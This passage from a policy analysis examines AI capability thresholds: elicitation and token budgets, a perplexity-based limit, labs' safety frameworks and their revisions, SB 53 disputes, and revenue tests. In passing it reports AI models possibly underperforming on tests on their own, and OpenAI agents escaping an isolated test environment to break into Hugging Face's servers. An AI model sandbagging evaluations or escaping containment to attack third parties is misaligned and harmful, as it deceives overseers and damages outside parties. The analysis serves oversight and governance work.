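A developer could choose whichever method of scoring cheating suited it if nobody had fixed one in advance. METR believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers might get different results even if they score cheating the same way.

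### Weak tests and low scores

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability. A tester may write better prompts, fine-tune the model, or give it more attempts and computing time. The tester also chooses the harness (or scaffold), which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory of earlier steps and decides when it stops. A high score from an honest attempt is good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough.

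Suppose a model solves a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. If a test allows only one attempt, the model will usually fail. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success, so the single-attempt result understates the risk.

Estimates of how much the harness affects scores vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. On a similar benchmark, it cites differences of up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances.

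But Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of no more than 8 points, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. The harnesses differed much more in efficiency, and some used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. An inefficient harness could therefore lower a model's score a lot in a test with a tight token limit, even if it made little difference otherwise.

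*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) helps reconcile these results, because it found that the effect of the harness depends on the benchmark. It also found that a harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Two tests could therefore give a model the same hacking score even if only one revealed that it could complete the most dangerous task.

A limit on computing time can hide abilities in the same way. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that for about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks, models succeeded only when they could use at least ten million tokens per task, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget in these tests raised the success rate by about the same amount, so testers have no obvious point at which to stop. Going from one million tokens to two million would help about as much as going from 50 million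 to 100 million, with a fiftieth of the extra tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models benefit more from large inference budgets. A developer that keeps the same budget for each new model could therefore understate its progress without changing the test. An auditor who checked only whether the developer tested both models the same way would find nothing wrong.

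Larger token budgets don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from many more tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did find gains on Cybench, but they were very uneven. On a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

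One explanation, from AISI as summarised by The Decoder, is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. On a medical benchmark without such feedback, the models stopped improving within the standard budget. If AISI is right, a small budget understates hacking ability more than medical knowledge. Questions about biological weapons may be closer to the medical case, but these studies don't establish that.

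*Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how weak elicitation affects published academic research, and cites a METR finding that elicitation made more difference than model version on some tasks. A developer could therefore support a claim of low risk with independent papers that used only a basic setup. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

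A developer could also make a model deliberately underperform on a test, or a model might do so on its own. Either would resemble Volkswagen's software for recognising emissions tests.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on prompts or harnesses. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests comparing developers by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

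log-perplexity = −(1/n) × sum of log(probability given to each correct token)

This is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws for training compute, and a lower value means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that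 he has not set a first limit or a date.

Perplexity would capture gains from better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. For this reason, a METR employee known online as Tenobrus considers it better than compute alone, a personal view that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits on AI development.

But developers divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose one developer's tokeniser splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and another's splits it into 300. If both models predict the text equally well, with a total loss of 200, their log-perplexities are 200/250 = 0.80 and 200/300 = 0.67. The second model would seem to have passed the range where Pachocki expects major new abilities, although it predicts the text no better than the first.

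Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the original text, so both models in the example would score about 0.29. Microsoft has also published a result for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokeniser.

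The choice of test data is harder to fix. OpenAI's code is private, and Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use it. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2's and GPT-3's general abilities because of what OpenAI trained them on. A developer that trained on less code would also look less advanced on this test, even if its model were just as capable in biology. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity distorts the shape of its chart. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

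The most serious objection is that perplexity leaves out post-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that time to post-training and reasoning, and perplexity would have reflected almost none of that progress. Pachocki describes such methods as drawing out abilities that pre-training has already created, but a regulator has to deal with those abilities wherever they came from.

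The limits would also be hard to set because nobody knows the irreducible loss for OpenAI's test data, which is the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach on it. Pachocki expects that as models approach this level, ever smaller improvements in log-perplexity will produce ever larger gains in ability. A small measurement error near a limit could then correspond to a large difference in ability.

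Developers can now boast about a low perplexity, but if there were a limit, a developer close to it would prefer a higher one and could argue for whichever test data gave it. For now, Mowshowitz would be content to see how perplexity changes within each developer's own series of models. He suggests that Anthropic may be unable to publish its figures before 14 December 2026 because of legal restrictions following its stock market listing.

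### Reporting standards, advance plans and outside testers

A reporting standard makes it easier to see how a developer ran a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reports on chemical and biological tests, with examples of good practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to compare three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. Readers of a detailed report can spot a small token budget or a poor harness, but not a test that the developer ran and left out.

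Pre-registration deals with that problem more directly. Before testing, a developer would record the model version, how many attempts and tokens it will allow, and how it will treat cheating, and it would then publish every result. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena make all private scores permanent and limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. If outsiders knew how many versions a developer had tried, they could correct for luck with Yang and Chen's method.

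A developer could still run a benchmark informally, choose the setup that gives the result it wants, and only then register the test. This would be much harder if an outside tester held the tasks and kept them secret.

To deal with weak elicitation, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting scores across a range of computing budgets, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several harnesses. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. A large developer can afford the extra computing. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 100 million tokens per attempt, would cost $500,000. That is little compared with a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, but more than most academic groups could pay.

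A rule could also require testers to try as hard as a likely attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's policy 75% on this criterion. The policy commits the company to fine-tuning, using suitable tools and considering what resources attackers have, but it lost marks for not explaining what those resources were. Without that detail, a company can put in almost any level of effort and claim to have matched an attacker.

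Outside testers have less reason to want a particular result, but they depend on the developer for access. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's unedited reasoning and what it calls a "railfree" version, both of which should help elicit the model's capabilities. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An outside test would be stronger evidence if the tester could publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

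### Capability scores and the five questions

None of the rules discussed so far imposes duties automatically at a particular test score, so the legal burden is smaller than at a compute threshold. The Commission may still consider scores when it designates a model. A law that set its threshold on a score for dangerous abilities would give developers a much stronger reason to run weak tests.

A developer can't easily aim for a particular score on a single test because scores vary by chance. But if it can run many tests in private, it can keep testing until a result falls on the side of the threshold it wants, then report that result. Perplexity is easier to control because a developer can track it during training and stop the run just short of a limit.

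A developer can lower a reported test score by publishing an unlucky result or setting a small token budget, and neither makes the model less capable. A smaller training run reduces performance at least a little. Of the indicators discussed so far, test scores therefore give developers the most room to change the report without changing the model. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on a single scoring decision.

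Outsiders can repeat a public benchmark once a model is on the market, but they often need special access to test dangerous abilities because a released model may refuse dangerous requests. Customers and competitors also have good reason to expose an inflated score, and the gap between Meta's two versions of Maverick became public within days of the launch. Hardly anyone outside government and a few testing organisations has a comparable reason to prove that a developer understated its model's abilities.

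## Developers' own release thresholds

The leading AI companies have their own safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and set a level for each at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company writes the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. It can also change the threshold by revising its framework, whereas it would have to lobby the European Union to change the EU's compute threshold.

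These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but under California's SB 53 a large developer that breaks its own framework can now be acting unlawfully.

### Who makes the decision

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers. The same two officials propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

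Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold, so a low assessment also removes the requirement for a review, much as Spanish firms avoided closer tax inspection by reporting revenue under €6 million. As safeguards, the Trust can ask for a review at any time, and at least 200 employees see the full report and can object to it.

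OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall risk does not increase. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar structure.

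### Multiples of effective compute

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, timed its tests partly by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods. A model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor and twice as efficient methods has four times the effective compute. Anthropic promised a new round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute needed for a dangerous ability. Effective compute could grow fourfold between rounds of tests, so the buffer left a little room for error.

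Whether a model reaches the multiple depends partly on the developer's estimate of its own progress. Suppose a developer uses 2.5 times as much compute as before. If it judges its methods to be 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 3.75-fold and no test is due. If it judges them to be 1.7 times as efficient, the growth is 4.25-fold and a test is due. Outsiders could not tell which estimate was better.

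In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results. The current policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic issues Risk Reports on a regular schedule, and separately analyses a newly released model if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

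### Doubling the pace of AI progress

The current policy's main numerical threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it had meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, but that readers could take the test to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress, so the intended threshold is probably harder to reach.

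Version 3.4, from July 2026, has a longer definition. Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues. A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

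Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, or a ninefold gain in effective compute. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year. A 60-fold gain would fall well short. But if a developer put the normal rate at sevenfold, the threshold would be only 49-fold, and the same 60-fold gain would exceed it. Whether a year's progress crosses the threshold therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which Anthropic chooses.

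The July version also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have cut progress to threefold a year and AI systems doing research brought it back up to ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic argues that a steady trend is a reason to expect more of the same, and says it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is sensible, but under this rule Anthropic could automate a large share of its research without crossing the threshold.

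### Disputes over whether a duty applied

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report it normally publishes with a major model. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Critics objected that it was clearly better than its predecessor at writing code, and that outsiders rely on system cards to learn how a company tests its models. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it argued that the model was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card. It also opened a website with results from some of its safety tests, but did not publish a separate card for GPT-4.1.

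Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had labelled the model experimental and held that a card was due only at general release, although the public could already use the model. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking that promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The Seoul promises were voluntary, so no authority could rule on who was right.

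Each company relied on a label it chose itself, "not frontier" in one case and "experimental" in the other. Neither case proves concealment, because anyone could see that a report was missing. Delay still matters, because a report that arrives three weeks late can't inform decisions about whether to use the model in those weeks.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was more serious because SB 53 was already in force. OpenAI released this programming model in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent a model at that level from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its published framework and therefore state law.

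OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. According to Fortune (2026), the group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies beyond following a plan they choose themselves.

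OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it explained it only when it released a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. A court would normally be wary of a party that drafts a rule, finds it ambiguous and then interprets it in its own favour.

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law, and there seems to have been no public ruling on the complaint. In November 2026 the attorney general sued OpenAI over a different matter, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

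SB 53 may have the side effect of rewarding vague wording, because critics can more easily prove in court that a company broke a commitment with a precise threshold than a promise to use its judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI also had other reasons to keep their wording flexible, and Anthropic was moving in that direction well before the law took effect.

### Thresholds rewritten near a release

Companies have often revised these policies shortly before or after a model came close to a threshold.

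| Date | Change | Circumstances | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended a three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer | It had missed the interval by three days and had not designed one set of tests around the buffer | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, and nobody could predict the buffer with confidence |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | It first applied the standard eight days later | Theft by employees adds little to the risks that the standard addresses |
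| February 2026 | Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with narrower ones | It was finding one research threshold increasingly hard to rule out | A developer that pauses alone may leave less careful ones in the lead |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework | Eleven days earlier it had been unable to rule out its Critical level for a new model | The framework needed to cover risks during training more fully |

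Developers' motives for changing their policies are not public, although the dates of the changes are. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. If a developer released an important model every 60 days and revised its policy at random times, about 23% of the revisions, or roughly two out of eight, would fall in the two weeks before a release. A single revision just before a launch is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and the content of the change matters more than its date.

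ASL-3 is Anthropic's set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its parameters. Until May 2025, the only insiders its security safeguards did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so it no longer had to protect the model against its most capable employees. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

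Anthropic said the biological and chemical threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without its protections. It argued that these people are more likely to find a way around the safeguards than to get a stolen copy, and that only a few employees could steal one. This is a reasonable argument about amateurs, though a single thief could still put the model in many hands by publishing it. To judge the motive, an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on 22 May. If it couldn't, the change saved it from delaying the model or breaking its policy; otherwise, the change gained it nothing at the launch.

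Some evidence suggests that developers don't always try to evade their own thresholds. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined that the model needed them. If it had only wanted to avoid the burden, it could have kept testing and left the model at the lower level.

### The end of the general pause commitment

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 separates measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have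 one. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on all developers. If one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument may be right, but any company that wanted to keep up with its rivals could use it, and outsiders can't easily test it.

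Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved judgements "more subjective than we would like". The automated-research threshold in the current policy is much higher, requiring either the replacement of all research staff or the doubling described above. Anthropic therefore raised the threshold at about the time its models were approaching it.

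Anthropic still does similar work after the change, however. Before it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of a model above AI R&D-4 pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. With Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and its Risk Reports now cover similar topics. The larger loss was the commitment to pause, which depended on a threshold that outsiders could argue about.

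*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy replied that the old text had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written that it would pause only if others did the same. The old text did permit the change, but the change was still substantial because employees, customers and legislators had relied on the commitment more than on the amendment clause.

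### When a developer declares the costly level

OpenAI has several times put a model in a higher category than its evidence required. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without firm proof that the model could help an amateur cause serious harm. It did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. The second decision exposed it to the Midas Project's complaint, because a model below High would not have needed the disputed safeguards. If critics and prosecutors pursue only the companies that declare a high level, other companies will learn to declare a lower one.

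The incident at Hugging Face raised the opposite suspicion. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, when its agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) quoted Johnston and a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, who both thought the episode met OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions about it.

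The definition leaves room for argument. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The agents had used unknown flaws without human guidance, which fits part of the definition. But they had broken into only one company, and it is debatable whether its servers were "hardened". OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, at High.

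*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already described the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also warned that a threshold for automation would miss a model that greatly helped human hackers but did not yet automate their work.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a newer model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones, during which the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert tests, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

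A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI could have tried to avoid the rating by calling the evidence incomplete, at least on the results it published. It could also have rewritten the definition first, since it had already announced that it would revise the framework. Instead, it rated Astra using the same wording it had used on 7 August.

### What the Critical rating cost

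OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run, and new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. If that work cost $100 million, the monitoring would add about $20 million, almost three times the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a whole training run at the European threshold.

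Only some of these measures resulted from the rating. OpenAI had begun to restrict its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face attack, and its monitoring of training runs that used tools also covered models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rating added strict isolation for all Astra work and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also limited what OpenAI could sell. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features.

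But OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". A danger rating also advertises a model's power, especially to security firms that want the best tools. This offsets some of the rating's burden, and crossing a compute threshold brings a developer no similar benefit.

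OpenAI was also under growing legal pressure. On 4 August, three days before its first statement about Astra, a group of states complained in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had failed to make sure its testing environment was really isolated. Giving its next model a low rating would have been risky if that model later escaped too. OpenAI attributes its statement to test results from the previous few days. That is plausible, and the letter's timing doesn't disprove it.

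Liability can also discourage candour. California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) and called its safety promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A company's lawyers might conclude that any published warning or promise could be used as evidence against it. OpenAI denies neglecting the problem and argues that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

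Caution, reputation and fear of liability all favoured a high rating for Astra, so the case can't show which mattered most. It shows that a developer will sometimes accept a high rating despite the burden it brings. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have done so without a recent scandal, or for a model that a competitor was about to overtake.

### Release thresholds and the five questions

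Each company decides how much of a burden crossing its own threshold brings. For Astra the burden was considerable, but the current Anthropic policy lets a company that is not clearly ahead cross the research threshold without promising to delay. Competition adds to the temptation to game thresholds, because a rival with a looser framework faces a smaller burden. OpenAI's proposal for common limits, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) also covers, would reduce the disadvantage of having a stricter framework and stop any one company from rewriting the limits alone.

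A developer that can interpret or move its own threshold doesn't need to place a model precisely below it. It can also choose when to test, how hard to probe the model's capabilities, and whether to call a release experimental. None of these choices makes the model less capable, so the developer may be able to stay below its threshold without losing any performance. To stay below a compute threshold, however, it has to give up at least a little training or find a favourable way to count the compute.

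The result depends almost entirely on the company's own classification, because terms such as "hardened", "significantly more capable" and "substantially attributable" have no agreed measurement. This flexibility is useful because a fixed test can miss a new danger or force a company to treat a harmless model as dangerous, which is the reason Anthropic gives for abandoning prespecified tests. Its published record of changes, with dates and reasons, at least lets outsiders see when it moved a threshold. A stronger rule would apply each loosened threshold only to models whose training began after the change, so a company could not relax a standard for a model it was about to release.

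Outsiders have so far been able to check whether a company published a report on time, but seldom whether its rating was right. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were sound. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.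 The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so OpenAI will still decide whether its next model is High or Critical.

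## Revenue and spending thresholds, and rules that combine several tests

American lawmakers increasingly consider a developer's finances as well as its model's compute when deciding who has the heaviest duties. One aim is to spare small firms. In SB 53, California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A financial test also changes what a developer would have to manipulate. Customers, auditors and tax authorities keep their own records of a company's revenue, but few people outside a developer know how it counted its training compute.

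### What the laws and bills count

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A developer with less revenue only has to produce a basic transparency report and report incidents within 15 days.

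New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use a $500 million revenue test. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and *SB 53 FAQs* noted that only two developers were then known to have met both the compute and the revenue test. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

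According to a California Assembly analysis, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that each cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. As computing gets cheaper, developers can train larger models without reaching a dollar threshold. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If prices halved, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and models trained with amounts between those two figures would no longer be covered.

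The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, counts a company's total spending on AI development. On the first day of each month, a developer adds up its own and its affiliates' revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier in the bill as introduced | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
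| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Published risk framework, annual independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Their June discussion draft had used a revenue test of $500 million (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, but its full text was still unpublished ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade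 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The thresholds may therefore change. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

### Reasons to regulate the company

Many safety duties concern how a company works. A developer usually has one security team to protect its models from theft, one procedure for incidents and one group that approves releases. It may also have dozens of models that differ only by a little fine-tuning, and repeating every duty for each would achieve little. For this reason, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models.

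A company-wide spending test also avoids some disputes about what counts. In the hypothetical teacher-and-student project, the compute total varied almost sixfold depending on the counting method. A test of total AI spending includes the cost of the teacher and the failed runs, regardless of which model they were for.

Such a rule also makes it harder to hide an "incognito" teacher. Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it keeps the model in-house. If it also meets the revenue test, it must assess the risks of using that model internally.

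Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A spending test also gives a growing developer some warning, because the developer can see its three-year total approaching $1 billion.

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act regulates companies on their finances alone, though. A company that spends $20 billion on AI has no duties under either if its largest model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations, so the questions about how to count compute still matter.

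### Small revenue, large model

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but it doesn't reliably show whether the company's model is dangerous. Investors may fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything, and an open-weight developer may give its best model away. The table applies the two sets of tests to five invented developers.

| Invented developer | Largest model (operations) | Revenue last year / over three years | AI spending over three years | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
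|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $4 billion | Lighter duties | Lowest tier |
| Growing startup | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million / $200 million | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Large |
| Retail group trying out AI | 1.1 × 10^26 | $40 billion / $115 billion | $600 million | Heavier duties | Lowest tier |
| Leading AI company | 5 × 10^26 | $8 billion / $12 billion | $25 billion | Heavier duties | Very large |
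| Company with efficient methods | 9 × 10^25 | $2 billion / $3 billion | $3 billion | None | None |

The laboratory with no product is the most worrying case. It has spent $4 billion and trained a larger model than the startup, but it has fewer duties under the FRONTIER Act because it has no sales. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can presumably pay for an audit, so adding a revenue test mainly excuses well-funded laboratories that have little to sell.

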